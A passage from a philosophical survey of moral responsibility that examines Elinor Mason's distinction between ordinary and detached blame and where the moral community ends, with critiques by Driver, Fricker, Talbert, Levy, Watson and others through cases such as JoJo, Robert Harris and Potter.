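Detached blame also does not require the agent to have made any mistake in forming his beliefs. Mason makes this point in response to William FitzPatrick's discussion of Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. FitzPatrick argues that Potter should have known better, because he had every opportunity to inform himself but indulged vices such as brushing aside opposing arguments. Mason rejects this claim if Potter never had any inkling that he was doing wrong, but she thinks FitzPatrick does not need it. Potter is open to detached blame because he acts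 viciously and the viciousness is his own.

Mason thinks that learning about the poison should weaken his wife's blame of Kleinbart, but the hypnosis condition does not explain why. Hypnosis and poison are both external causes, but the poison works slowly and changes what he cares about. By the time of the dinner party, his indifference may fit with everything else he values. It is his attitude in the sense that Mason requires, so she needs a separate claim about how people came to be as they are.

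### What a damaging history changes

Watson holds that a bad history like Harris's can reduce accountability but does not affect attributability. T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view, but he thinks history affects substantive responsibility, which concerns the burdens a person should have to bear given the choices he had. For example, Scanlon holds that someone whose circumstances made it very hard to avoid addiction should not forfeit society's help in overcoming it.

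Mason thinks they have this the wrong way round. She points out that many people would help any addict who needed it, whether he was "raised by wolves or by nice people in the suburbs". She also thinks we want rules and laws to apply consistently. If JoJo came before an international criminal court, she says, nobody would be interested in his upbringing, since most people who end up there had bad backgrounds of some sort. This is too quick, because courts in many countries do consider a defendant's childhood at sentencing, and juries in American death-penalty cases must be free to take it into account. Mason has already argued that a sad childhood would not reduce Tony Blair's ordinary blameworthiness. That leaves detached blame as the kind that a bad history weakens.

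She supports this by comparing Harris with an imaginary double, whom Watson calls a "bad apple". The double has the same character and commits the same murders, but nothing went wrong in his childhood. To Mason, the double seems really evil, while the real Harris seems like a product of his environment. If calling someone evil only described his qualities, his past would be irrelevant. But Mason thinks we are judging an agent, and once we learn what was done to Harris, we see him as "more object than subject".

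Watson could accept that our feelings about the two men differ but say that we condemn both equally, and that we also pity the real Harris, which makes it unpleasant to dwell on condemning him. Mason replies only that this does not seem right to her. Comparing the two men cannot settle the disagreement, because either view would lead us to expect people to hesitate over Harris. We would have to know whether people who pity Harris condemn him any less, and they may not be able to tell this even about themselves.

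Mason distinguishes JoJo from his father, Jo, by the same reasoning. Mason imagines that Jo grew up in a fairly liberal society and took power in a bloody coup. Jo had every chance to become something else, so our detached blame applies to him in full. JoJo's upbringing damaged him, mainly by impairing his ability to see the world as it is. He trusts his inner circle too much and pays too little attention to other evidence. We should still hold both men to account in practice. Only our view of them differs, and Mason thinks we see JoJo as less of an agent.

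Jo is one of the people Mason calls moral outliers. They had a normal background and moral education, but they knowingly cause suffering in pursuit of money or power and sincerely think it permissible. Mason's examples range from executives who market infant formula aggressively in poor countries to people who start wars. Many such people are deceiving themselves, and she would blame them in the ordinary way. The rest, whose badness has no apparent source, are her purest case of detached blame. We "disapprove, despise, disavow", and nothing in their past moderates this. It makes no difference that they presumably lack some capacity for moral understanding.

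Mason thinks the ancient slaveholders deserve ordinary blame for what they knew at some level to be wrong and detached blame for the rest. The detached blame is weaker because anyone in their position would have found it extremely hard to reach the truth, so we see them partly as products of their world. Mason treats Rosen's 1952 father in much the same way. She counts his blindness to his daughter's right to develop her talents as a moral failing and not a simple error of fact, but most people around him shared that blindness.

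Mason partly sees a difficulty with the outliers. She accepts Watson's point that something must have gone wrong with them, if not in their upbringing then in their genes or brains. She also says that if we discovered the cause, such as a genetic mutation or a reaction to some protein, our blame would weaken just as it does for Harris. Detached blame therefore stays at full strength only while the badness is unexplained. This is believable as a description of how people react, since newspaper readers are often surer that a murderer is evil than his biographer is. But blameworthiness is supposed to concern whether blame fits its target, and whether blame fits Jo cannot depend on how much neurologists have discovered. If there is always a cause to find, the newspaper readers' blame may just be uninformed.

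Mason replies that only some causes count as damage. Everyone has a history, but JoJo's damaged him in a way that ours did not. She defers a full account of damage, and one is hard to supply. We might say that someone is damaged if he has lost, or never developed, a capacity he would otherwise have had. This covers the poisoned Kleinbart, who once loved his wife, and also Harris, since Mason stipulates that he would probably have been normal if his upbringing had been. But it doesn't clearly cover a man born with a mutation, and Mason wants the discovery of the mutation to weaken blame too. If instead anything that leaves a person unable to grasp morality counts as damage, then all the outliers are damaged and nobody is left to blame at full strength.

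### Blame without ill will

In 2015, Mason treated detached blame as a response to bad will. She argued that moral ignorance can itself be a form of bad will, so that someone who doesn't see that whipping slaves is wrong shows contempt for them by that failure alone. By 2019 she had dropped the requirement of bad will. According to Björnsson and Bykvist's review of her book *Ways to be Blameworthy*, detached blame is now a reaction to a bad action or to some bad feature of the agent, and is no longer essentially concerned with quality of will.

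One of the book's examples is Bill, who grew up in an entirely sexist environment and sincerely believes women are too silly to have power or responsibility. He feels no hostility toward women and has not avoided any evidence, and Mason holds that Bill's will is not bad. But Bill treats women as if they were children, and he would readily say he meant to. As Driver describes the view, detached blame fits Bill because what he did was objectively wrong and he does not disavow it.

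Driver suggests that Bill does have a poor quality of will. His upbringing may have caused his attitudes toward women, but they are poor attitudes, he endorses them, and they reflect what he values. She adds that this leaves Mason's basic distinction intact, because Bill still cannot recognise that he did wrong. Her description of Bill is very close to Mason's own 2015 view of the morally ignorant, which seems better than Mason's later one. If Bill's will is fine, it is hard to say what we hold against him, rather than merely regretting what he did. Someone who thinks women are too silly to be in charge of anything has a low regard for them, even if he is polite.

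There was a reason to loosen the requirement, however. The book also discusses a man who does everything he can to control his racist motives but sometimes fails. Björnsson and Bykvist report that Mason gives him ordinary praise for the effort and detached blame for the failures. This verdict is attractive because the people he treats badly have something to complain about, and he also deserves credit for fighting his racism. But it does not fit well with what she says about Bill, who is open to detached blame partly because he stands by his conduct. The struggling man presumably does not stand by his failures, so standing by an act cannot be necessary for detached blame. He also grasps Morality well, or he would not be trying to control his motives.

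### Does the category hold together?

Flanders thinks Mason does not always distinguish detached blame clearly enough from Strawson's objective attitude, which makes her proposal look less original than it is. Taking the objective attitude involves treating people as objects, and Mason does not want detached blame to do that. Flanders suggests that the link between the two is psychological rather than conceptual: we may start by blaming someone in a detached way and end up treating him as an object, but the two are different.

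Detached blame can look like avoiding a hazard. A woman might move house to get away from a cruel neighbour, and her friend might move to get away from a river that floods. But if the woman also despises her neighbour, she sees him as responsible for how he behaves, and nobody despises a river. So the distinction is real, at least for emotions like contempt and disdain. Fear and avoidance don't establish it, because people can fear and avoid a river too.

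Accepting Flanders's suggestion commits Mason to a stronger claim about agency. Her explanation of how history weakens blame relies on a continuum from detached blame to the objective attitude, along which we see the wrongdoer as less and less of an agent. If the continuum is only psychological, it explains why our contempt for Harris tends to fade when we read about his childhood, but it doesn't show that the contempt ought to fade. To show that, Mason has to hold that agency itself comes in degrees and that a childhood like Harris's really reduces it.

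The objections that Driver raises against Mason's account of ordinary blame also cause trouble here. When the woman whose brother cheated her cuts him off, her blame has every outward feature of detached blame, although he understands morality as well as she does. Only her silent demand for an acknowledgement makes it ordinary. If Driver is right that blame between people who share the same values need not involve a demand, the absence of a demand doesn't distinguish detached blame either. (Driver had earlier questioned how McKenna's conversational model handles private blame, and McKenna defended the model in *Quality of Will, Private Blame and Conversation* (2016).)

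The simplest repair is to stop reserving detached blame for outsiders. A person must grasp Morality to be a fitting target of ordinary blame, but contempt and withdrawal don't require that their target lack that grasp. "Detached" would then describe a way of blaming rather than a class of people. Mason already moves in this direction with Kleinbart and the man who fights his racism. She also allows, as Flanders notes, that blame can be "patchy", so that we blame the same person in the ordinary way for some things and in a detached way for others. Flanders would go further, because our blame can change over time even for the same behaviour, as it does when children grow up. The repair would make Mason's account less neat, since the kind of blame we use would no longer show whether we think someone is an outsider.

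Björnsson and Bykvist object that the book classifies some ordinary blame as detached. On their reading, it has to count blaming people for giving too little weight to a particular harm as detached blame. But such blame aims at a response from the wrongdoer, so it is odd to call it detached, and it is common enough to be called "ordinary". Markovits similarly argues that detached blame does not make up for the loss of ordinary blame towards all the people whom the reflexivity requirement exempts from it. A citizen who is furious with a sincere but callous minister wants him to see what he has done, so being allowed to despise him instead is little comfort. Markovits concludes that we should drop the requirement and explain blame by how much people care about what matters morally.

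These complaints are strong against the book but weaker against Mason's 2024 position, which makes ordinary blame fit many more people. She now needs detached blame mainly for someone who is "not even on the bus", having grown up without any glimpse of true morality. This makes the category more coherent and much smaller. In 2015 she offered Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il as real versions of JoJo. In 2024 she says that the extreme cases are usually fictional, and the two she names are JoJo and Bill.

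## Where does a moral community end?

Even if very few real people are outside the moral community, as Mason now thinks, she has to explain what would put someone there. A person can be an outsider by origin, if he grew up somewhere else or in an unusual way; by standards, if he does not share our moral outlook; or by relationships, if we have nothing to do with him or have cut him off. JoJo, the dictator's son, is an outsider in all three ways, so his case cannot show which one matters. Mason's other examples show that it is the standards.

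### Origin and relationships

Mason counts Jo, JoJo's father, as an outsider even though he grew up in a fairly liberal society. In her 2015 paper, she says that people who do not grasp morality are not part of our moral community, whether or not they suffered moral damage in childhood, because "they do not share our values". A foreign upbringing does not make someone an outsider. In her 2024 replies, Mason insists that most people, "from all walks of life and all places", share a basic ethical framework, and she stresses that she does not just mean university professors like herself.

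Upbringing matters because people usually acquire their grasp of Morality through it, so someone who grows up without a glimpse of Morality probably lacks that grasp. But upbringing is only evidence of what a person understands, and it can mislead. If JoJo had somehow left the palace knowing that torture is wrong, then on Mason's account we could blame him in the ordinary way for torturing people. By the same reasoning, the heating agent's strange origin would not by itself make it an outsider, though Mason does not apply her view to machines.

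Ordinary blame also doesn't depend on having a relationship with the wrongdoer. In 2015 Mason thought that ancient slaveholders, who died thousands of years ago, deserved ordinary blame for some of what they did. Yet she says that Kleinbart and his wife do not share a community of values, even though they still go to dinner parties together. Carlsson quotes a passage from Mason's book that might suggest relationships matter, because it says that wrongdoers ought to accept blame if they want to "carry on in good standing in the moral community". But a member can lose good standing and still belong to the community, as an embezzler does if his friends have all dropped him but he still understands what he did to them.

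Mason treats relationships as a sign of shared standards. She points out that we can stay close to people whose ethical views differ widely from ours, and adds that these people are not moral monsters. But closeness is weak evidence of shared standards, since many moral monsters have had devoted friends.

Sharing the standards takes more than knowing what they are. Carlsson reads Mason as requiring that an agent both understand the standards of true morality and accept that they apply to her. A historian can accurately describe a medieval knight's code of honour without believing that he is bound by it himself. If someone knew true morality only in that way, violating it would not be a failure by her own standards.

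### The threshold

People understand morality to different degrees, and Mason holds that someone who understands it well enough belongs to the moral community and is open to ordinary blame. Björnsson and Bykvist, reviewing *Ways to be Blameworthy*, say that the person's grasp has to be "in the ballpark". Mason explains the threshold mainly through examples. She says little about where it lies and thinks there is little more to say.

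JoJo and Bill, the sincere sexist who grew up in a completely isolated community, are clearly below the threshold. Most people are clearly above it, including many who are badly wrong about something. Mason mentions the homophobic Aunt Bertha, a dear friend who is a hard-core Kantian, and a lovely neighbour who voted for Trump. She regards them all as ordinary people making ordinary mistakes.

Mason denies that racist, sexist and homophobic beliefs differ in how far outside Morality they place a person. Two people can even have much the same prejudice while one is inside Morality and the other is outside it. Bill and Solomon (the professor who ignores his female colleagues' work) both underrate women, but Solomon already believes that sexism is bad. Whether a person is inside Morality depends on how the prejudice fits with the rest of their outlook. Mason thinks that in most people it fits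 badly and they fail to see this.

Mason's borderline case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape although he believes it is wrong. Björnsson and Bykvist report that, in Mason's book, Huck deserves some esteem for his concern for Jim but lacks the grasp of Morality that ordinary praise requires. That seems to place him outside the moral community, but in 2024 Mason says he is on the border. Zoë Johnson King, one of the critics Mason is answering, wonders whether Mason thinks Huck's good instincts make up for his racist beliefs. If so, Johnson King wants to know how, since she sees nothing that would make up for the homophobia in Mason's other example.

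Mason's remarks about how beliefs fit together suggest that Aunt Bertha needs no compensating factor because her homophobia conflicts with most of what she believes about how to treat people. Huck's racism conflicts with much less of what he believes. When he reasons from what adults have taught him, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in. His feelings about Jim hold him back, but it is unclear whether a feeling he cannot put into words counts as part of his grasp of Morality.

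Mason expects other borderline cases, such as an individual or a whole society moving from one morality to another. She has no firm view about these cases and thinks that is the right attitude. Her attitude is reasonable because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, as the boundary between childhood and adulthood does.

A more worrying problem is that Mason leaves open what people above the threshold have to grasp. According to Johnson King, Mason suggested at a conference that Morality is basically about doing right by sentient beings, those that can feel. But some Kantians think it is about doing right by rational beings, which would leave out most animals. If people have to grasp Mason's version, these Kantians miss the central point, yet she has no doubt that her Kantian friend is in the moral community. If they only have to accept something looser, such as that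 other people's interests matter, Bill may be above the threshold too. He feels no hostility toward women and may look after them as conscientiously as a good parent looks after children.

### Getting there alone or with help

Mason's most useful explanation is that the boundary of the moral community depends on how a person could come to a better view. Aunt Bertha could reach one alone by trying harder, but JoJo would need extensive education, so it would be pointless to tell him that he should have tried harder.

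"Alone" cannot mean without any help from other people, because hardly anyone improves morally that way. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (Mason and Wilson 2017) quotes Cheshire Calhoun's observation that terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" helped people to see moral issues they had missed. A decent office manager in 1960 had no such terms. He might have needed someone else to point out what was wrong with how his colleagues treated their secretaries, but he was surely not an outsider like JoJo.

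It may be better to ask what the help has to provide, although Mason does not put it this way. The manager needed only a description of what he was doing, which he could then judge by his existing views about decency and the abuse of power. Aunt Bertha may need only a pointed question from her niece. JoJo would have to learn that the people he rules have any claim on him, and he would not learn that from a new word for what he does to them.

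This way of drawing the contrast works for JoJo but raises a doubt about Bill. His belief that women are too silly to run anything is largely a mistake of fact. A few months working for a competent woman might correct it, if he already thinks competent people should be in charge. His isolation is a good reason not to expect him to have found this out, but it makes him look like someone with misleading evidence rather than someone who lacks the basic moral framework. Mason could stipulate that Bill would keep his opinion whatever he saw. That would make him a much clearer outsider, but it would also make it harder to believe her claim in the book that nothing is wrong with his will.

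### A wrong done inside a gap

Johnson King raises a more general puzzle about the threshold. A person can grasp Morality well enough overall and still have large gaps in her understanding. Suppose she does something wrong inside one of these gaps. Mason's book seems to commit her to four claims:

1. Someone whose overall grasp of Morality is good enough is open to ordinary blame when she does wrong.
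2. Ordinary blame fits only people who act wrongly by their own lights, because it reminds them of something they already know.
3. An overall grasp can be good enough and still have large gaps.
4. Someone who does wrong inside a gap is not acting wrongly by her own lights.

These claims cannot all be true. Suppose Aunt Bertha remarks at a wedding that two men should not raise children. Ordinary blame seems to fit her because she belongs to the moral community, but it also seems not to fit, because her moral beliefs give her no reason to think the remark is wrong, so there is nothing to remind her of. Detached blame is no easier to justify, because Mason reserves it for people who do not grasp Morality, and Bertha does.

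Johnson King considers the reply that if Bertha grasps Morality and does something wrong, then perhaps she knows deep down that it is wrong, and the blame is a reminder after all. Johnson King answers that this misunderstands what a gap is. A person's moral beliefs do not cover the parts of Morality that she fails to grasp, so she does not know them, even deep down.

Mason answers that, by her 2024 test, ordinary blame fits Bertha because Bertha could have reached a better view from principles she accepts. This solves the puzzle for any gap that a person could close by thinking harder, but not for an isolated gap, where someone understands Morality well in general but accepts nothing that would lead her to the truth on one topic.

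Mason says that the kind of case Johnson King focuses on is "vanishingly unlikely". If she means isolated gaps, her own earlier work suggests that they are not so rare. The 1952 father was presumably honest and kind in most of his dealings, yet Mason accepted in 2015 that his sexism involved no culpable error.

Another way to deal with such people is the "patchy" blame that Flanders identifies in his review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*. The 2015 paper already blames the father in this way, with ordinary blame for what he knew deep down was wrong and detached blame for his sincere sexism. In effect, it places him inside the moral community on most matters but outside it on his daughters' education.

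That is a sensible verdict on the father, but it makes the overall threshold largely unnecessary. If the kind of blame depends on whether he could have seen that a particular act was wrong, we have to ask this about each act separately, and his general grasp of Morality is only a rough guide to the answer. Calling JoJo an outsider then means that he could hardly ever have seen that what he was doing was wrong. Mason still writes as though having enough of a grasp makes a person open to ordinary blame for any wrong act. She could drop that assumption without losing much, and Bill would become easier to classify, since he might be an outsider about women and an insider about nearly everything else.

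Another assumption behind the puzzle is that ordinary blame works by reminding people of something. Jan Willem Wieland (2021), in *Ordinary and Detached Blameworthiness*, finds Mason's boundary plausible insofar as ordinary blame has that function. But he suggests that Mason's account would need some adjustment if such blame instead serves to pass on values to wrongdoers who do not hold them yet. When Bertha's niece tells her how the remark sounded to the couple at the next table, she may be reminding her aunt to be kind or teaching her something new, and she probably does not know which. If ordinary blame can properly do either, the niece does not have to find out first. Whether her blame fits would then depend more on what Bertha can learn than on what Bertha already accepts.

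### Blame across historical distance

Isolated gaps are easiest to find in the past, when people often held moral views that nobody around them questioned. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we should not judge past ways of life as right or wrong once they are distant enough from our own time. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010), Miranda Fricker argues against this and proposes a more limited view about blame.

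Williams distinguished between real and notional confrontations with another society's moral outlook. A confrontation is real if a group of us could adopt that outlook in our actual circumstances without losing our hold on reality or deceiving ourselves. Otherwise it is notional, and words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are out of place. Nobody today could live the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, and Williams compared condemning them to imagining Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices. He made an exception for judgements about whether a past society was just, and he held that confrontations between cultures in the modern world are always real.

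Fricker objects that this test puts the line in the wrong place. A group of Western liberals could not sincerely adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, or even that of the Victorians, although Williams did not mean to exempt either from judgement. She also sees no reason why judging an outlook should require being able to convert to it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, argues that reinterpreting what Williams meant by an "outlook" can overcome her criticisms.

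Fricker suspects that Williams was uneasy about blame in particular. He remarked, for example, that we can assess a society's justice without asking the "unhelpful question of whether anyone was to blame". So she keeps his relativism for blame and drops it for other moral judgements. She thinks blame is inappropriate if someone did wrong because his place in history or culture prevented him from having the relevant moral thought.

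Fricker's example is a schoolmaster who regularly caned boys a few decades ago. He took no sadistic pleasure in it, he was not deceiving himself, and he shared the general view that it was proper discipline. Fricker thinks what he did was bad but we should not blame him for it. If he had himself come to see caning as brutal and carried on, he would be blameworthy, though perhaps only slightly if he might have lost his job for refusing. She is also willing to blame Henry VIII for putting Anne Boleyn to death, because the Tudors were well able to see something wrong with killing one's wife.

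Fricker thinks we can also criticise someone without blaming him, and calls one form of this "moral-epistemic disappointment". It suits a schoolmaster who still complacently canes boys a few years later, when critics of the practice have begun to be heard but have not yet changed the general view. He might feel the same disappointment in himself after he retires. This disappointment is much milder than Mason's detached blame, which can include contempt.

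Fricker and Mason both think a blameworthy person should have known better, but they disagree about what could make that untrue of someone. Fricker thinks only the limits of a period or culture can. If a man sees nothing wrong with caning because his own teachers beat him until it seemed normal, she still considers him blameworthy, perhaps tragically so. Mason's 2024 test is whether the man could have reached the truth from what he accepts, so a private history can put him beyond ordinary blame if it left him without the basic moral framework.

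The same test may be harsher on the original schoolmaster than Fricker's is. He presumably believed that grown men should not hit people weaker than themselves, and he might have worked out from this that he should not hit his pupils, even though most of his contemporaries had not. It is hard to say how Fricker would judge JoJo, because she leaves open whether gang culture on an inner-city estate counts as a culture in her sense, and a dictator's palace raises the same question.

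### When a whole culture is wrong

Mason and Wilson argue that an error can be culpable even if nearly everyone shares it. They concentrate on cultures where there is only scant or obscure evidence against the dominant moral view. People often say that we could not reasonably expect an ordinary person to see through such a view. If they mean only that most people would not, Mason and Wilson reply that we have no good reason to set the standard for blame by what most people do. For example, most wealthy people may be failing in their obligations to the poor, and being in the majority would not excuse them.

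Perhaps people mean instead that the truth would be too difficult to see. Mason and Wilson find this thought in Fricker's earlier example of Herbert Greenleaf, a film character who doesn't take a woman's word seriously because he judges as men of his day routinely did. They reply that difficulty is a strange excuse when it comes from a fault in the person. They borrow FitzPatrick's description of George W. Bush as unusually incurious, certain, and fond of obsequious advisers. These traits may have made it hard for him to find out that he was wrong, but they are also what we blame him for.

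Mason and Wilson call such traits moral-epistemic vices. A person with one of these vices cares too little about the truth and about other people's well-being or fair treatment, usually because he cares more about something else. Arrogant people want to think of themselves as infallible. Lazy people want to stay comfortable, so they may blame crime on the innate character of criminals rather than admit that an unequal society produces crime and that they benefit from the inequality.

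A wish to conform belongs in the same category. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, subjects gave what they believed were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, but far fewer obeyed after seeing others refuse. Vegetarian campaigners suspect that conformity similarly affects meat eaters, who might be appalled by eating meat if it were less common.

On this view, the 1952 father is to blame for his ignorance if he accepted the usual opinion about girls because it was comfortable. He loved his daughter and wanted only good for her, so the fault would lie in how he came to hold the belief. This view is less forgiving than the one in the 2015 paper, but Mason and Wilson claim only that ignorance like his can be culpable. To show that it usually is, they would have to explain why some people saw the truth and others did not. They suggest that the people who saw it may have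 had better motives. Those people may also have been luckier, for example in what they read or whom they married. The argument does not apply to Rosen's ancient slaveholder, because nobody around him had ever questioned slavery.

Mason and Wilson do not say which kind of blame fits these vices. Mason's later replies imply that it is often ordinary blame, since she lists laziness among the obstacles that leave a person inside the moral community. How many people ordinary blame covers depends on how completely a culture can enclose its members. In a 2021 exchange with Hilkje Hänel, Mason doubted that people engulfed by an ideology should have known better. Hänel answered in *The Intricacies of Ideology and Ignorance* that ideology is fragmented. Moody-Adams had likewise argued that cultures have cracks, which is how they change. If Hänel and Moody-Adams are right, an ordinary sexist society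 would rarely produce anyone like Bill, who would have to come from somewhere as isolated as the community Mason invented for him.

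## Can an outsider be blamed in the ordinary way?

Suppose one of JoJo's prisoners survives and confronts him. On Mason's account, she may despise him, but it would be out of place for her to demand that he admit what he did to her. That is an odd thing to tell a torture victim, and some philosophers think Mason's view is mistaken. Others make arguments that point toward the same conclusion, though they don't draw it themselves.

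### Too little concern

Markovits holds a moral concern account of ordinary blame. Like Arpaly, Tim Schroeder, George Sher and Angela Smith, she thinks an act is open to ordinary blame if it shows too little care for what matters morally, so she does not need Mason's reflexivity requirement.

Her complaint that this requirement exempts too many people is strongest for those like the sincere but callous minister, who grasps Morality well enough but does not notice when he fails to live up to it. Someone could accept the complaint, drop the reflexivity requirement, and still exempt JoJo because he has no grasp of Morality at all. But JoJo would lose his exemption if lack of concern were enough for ordinary blame, since he certainly lacks concern for his prisoners. His upbringing and his ignorance would then be irrelevant.

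Mason needed several kinds of blame to explain why we hesitate to blame some wrongdoers, but Markovits thinks the moral concern view can explain more of this hesitation than Mason allows. An example from Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, shows one way it might. Admirers of Robert E. Lee point out that he joined the Confederacy out of loyalty to Virginia. Talbert assumes that Lee did wrong while believing that he was doing his duty. If Lee's only motives had been racial hatred and a wish to preserve slavery, he could have been just as sincere, but we would hardly excuse him for it. Talbert suspects that we are more lenient with the loyal Lee because his values are less repellent to us. A single kind of blame can therefore be stronger or weaker depending on how bad the attitudes behind the act were. This explains some of our hesitation, but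 not why Mason reacts differently to Robert Harris and his imaginary double, who have the same attitudes.

### What blame can teach

In their review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Björnsson and Bykvist suggest that blame can be revelatory. Imagine a man who talks over a colleague in every meeting and thinks he is being helpful. One day she loses her temper, and he looks back over the past year and realizes for the first time what he has been doing. Her anger is a familiar kind of blame, and it would be strange to say that it fits him only if he already half knew.

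Björnsson and Bykvist claim only that Mason's book gives us no reason to prefer her account to their alternative, not that the alternative is correct. They do not present their argument as a reason to blame complete outsiders. They allow that Mason may still be right to limit ordinary blame to people with a good enough grasp of Morality, since we may be entitled to expect real recognition only from them.

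Even so, Björnsson and Bykvist's suggestion could move the boundary. Mason's 2024 test is whether the wrongdoer could have reached a better view by his own efforts, while theirs depends on what he can see once someone has blamed him. A person might fail the first test and pass the second. For example, a landowner's son who has never heard a tenant speak freely may be unable to work out alone that tenants have any claim on him, but he may understand it at once when a woman he has evicted shouts at him in the street.

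Mason could reply that the woman is teaching him. If her words gave him an idea he could not have reached before, then it isn't true that he should have known better, and a patient explanation would have been more appropriate than anger. But her anger may be what makes him understand. He might have mistaken a patient explanation for a complaint about the rent, whereas her fury makes it hard to miss that she thinks he has wronged her.

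A bigger difficulty is deciding how much the blame itself may contribute to recognition. No single accusation would change JoJo's mind, but Mason thinks extensive education could, and accusations might be part of that education. If recognition counts however long it takes, almost nobody is an outsider. If it has to come quickly, whether blame fits JoJo may depend on how articulate his prisoner is, which should be irrelevant.

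### Blame as protest

On Talbert's view, the wrongdoer does not have to be able to recognise that the act is wrong. His main example, taken from FitzPatrick, is Potter, the ruthless businessman in *It's a Wonderful Life*. George Bailey's uncle mislays $8,000 and Potter keeps it, hoping that George's savings and loan company will fail, that George will be prosecuted for fraud, and that the town will then be easy to exploit. Suppose Potter also believes that all this is permissible.

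Neil Levy rejects FitzPatrick's claim that Potter should have known better. He argues that what we can reasonably expect of people depends on what they could do by reasoning from the beliefs and desires they actually have. Potter already gives opposing views as much attention as he thinks they deserve. Only chance or a glitch in his thinking could have led him to do better, so Levy concludes that blaming him would be unfair.

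Talbert accepts all of this except the conclusion. Potter knowingly harmed George for his own benefit, and even saw the harm as a point in favour of the plan. George would have no grounds for resentment if someone had forced Potter to keep the money, or if Potter had thought he was helping. But Potter's belief that he did nothing wrong doesn't remove anything that George resents. It may even add to the insult, since Potter thinks he has given George's interests the weight they deserve.

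Talbert treats one of Rosen's examples in the same way. A husband tells his wife a self-serving lie. He knows this is wrong, but a poor moral education has left him thinking that moral considerations do not usually decide what one should do. Rosen thinks the wife should pity him, since it is not his fault that he sees things this way. Talbert answers that the husband still sees things this way, no matter whose fault it is, and that his wife can protest that her interests ought to matter more to him and insist that he change.

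Levy's appeal to fairness is attractive because we normally excuse people who could not have avoided what they did. Talbert's explanation of why this excuse does not help Potter is the best part of his argument. A compulsion excuses because the person lacks the kind of control that would let the act express a view of the victim. Potter is in full control. He would have left George alone if he had seen a reason to, and he failed to see one because he thinks so little of George.

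Talbert also asks us to suppose that Potter's outlook did contain some reason to spare George, and that he harmed George anyway. If Potter's act was not already offensive enough for blame, Talbert cannot see how this addition would make it so. Mason could agree and still think that the addition matters, because it makes Potter someone from whom George can demand an admission.

Bernard Williams compared blame to advice that comes too late, because it tells people what they ought to have done. Advice is useless to someone who can't act on it, so on this comparison there is no point in blaming Potter. Talbert replies that George's statement that Potter ought not to have done it makes sense as a protest, even though it may be futile as advice, because George may simply be insisting on the moral fact that he himself deserved better.

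Protest does more than express contempt. The wife who insists that her husband change is speaking to him and asserting a claim against him. JoJo's prisoner does the same if she tells him that he had no right to do what he did, even if she knows he will laugh. Her protest is addressed to JoJo, as ordinary blame is, but it does not depend on any acknowledgement from him. Talbert therefore has a reply if Mason objects that this is merely detached blame, which can be furious and expects no answer.

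A drawback is that anyone can protest. Talbert holds that the reasons that matter most for blame are those of the victim and her sympathisers. An attacker may resent the person who injured him in self-defence, but Talbert says the rest of us will find this resentment unreasonable because we think the injury was justified. By the same reasoning, JoJo may resent a prisoner who spits at him, but we will dismiss this because we think our values are better than his. Mason can hardly object to that, since she also assumes that our moral outlook is roughly right. But when she blames someone in the ordinary way, she can point to something he already accepts, while a protester may have nothing to offer an outsider except her conviction that she is right.

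### Plants, Psychlops and psychopaths

We easily side with the victim when the outsider is Potter or JoJo, but Levy (2005) puts us in the outsider's place. Suppose that plants can be harmed, that this is a moral reason not to kill them or tread on them, and that none of us knows it. Many of us would then have caused a great deal of harm by walking across lawns. Levy thinks we would not be to blame, since we do not grasp the moral requirement and our ignorance is not our fault. He uses the example to argue that psychopaths are not blameworthy either. Shoemaker discusses a similar example in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and Talbert replies to it in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (2012).

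Talbert objects that Levy's example is about ignorance of fact. In it, we already believe that suffering matters but have not realised that plants suffer. Potter knows that he is causing suffering but does not think it counts against what he is doing. A fair comparison would be someone who knows that his footstep will cause a plant severe pain but wrongly believes that the pain is unimportant, and Talbert would blame that person.

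Talbert is right about Levy's example, but his own version does not put us in the outsider's place either. We condemn the man who ignores the plant's pain because we already think that pain matters. To be in JoJo's position, we would have to imagine a harm that we can detect but that is so unlike anything we care about that we could not see why it matters, however often someone explained it. If we kept causing this harm, Talbert's account implies that those who saw why it matters could fittingly resent us. We would probably find their resentment baffling and unfair. JoJo would presumably say the same about his prisoner's resentment, but few people would think that she should give it up for that reason.

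Levy and Shoemaker both conclude that failing to respect someone deserves blame only if the agent is able to understand the norm it is violating. In 2011 Gary Watson described a creature called Psychlops that illustrates this. Psychlops treats flavour as a reason to eat something and a tasty meal as a reason to act, but it recognises no other reasons. If it kills and eats a man, its behaviour implies the "judgment" that his death does not matter. But Watson thinks Psychlops is too simple to be malicious, and is merely ferocious.

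Philosophers in this debate use "psychopath" for an idealised figure who reasons well in general but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Dana Nelkin argued in 2015 that a psychopath may be no more capable of ill will than Psychlops is, because neither can see other people's interests as reasons. She therefore denies that psychopaths are even cruel. Levy sets a higher threshold for full blame, arguing in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions do not have the right kind of content to justify it.

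Watson's own position is in between. He points out that psychopaths live among us as colleagues and relatives, that they can endorse the pain they cause, and that they can oppose other people's aims simply because those people have them. He thinks this is enough to make them cruel, but that it makes no sense to hold them to moral demands because they cannot take part in mutual recognition. His view is close to Mason's view that we can condemn JoJo but cannot call him to account.

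Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, agrees with Watson that psychopaths are very different from Psychlops, but thinks this difference also makes resentment fitting. He imagines two people who each injure you knowingly, without justification, to get something they want. Neither thinks about whether it is right. One had the ability to realise that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath who never had it. Both foresee the same injury and act for the same reasons. Talbert does not think the first person's unused ability is enough to make her the only fitting target of resentment.

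Nelkin also compares cruelty with kindness. She would not call a psychopath kind if he gave people pleasure because he enjoyed seeing them have a good time, since he does nothing for anyone's sake. She thinks that enjoying other people's pain is likewise not enough for cruelty. Talbert replies that the psychopath is near enough to kind. If a stranger helps us and says it was a pleasure, we do not take back our thanks on learning that this was literally true.

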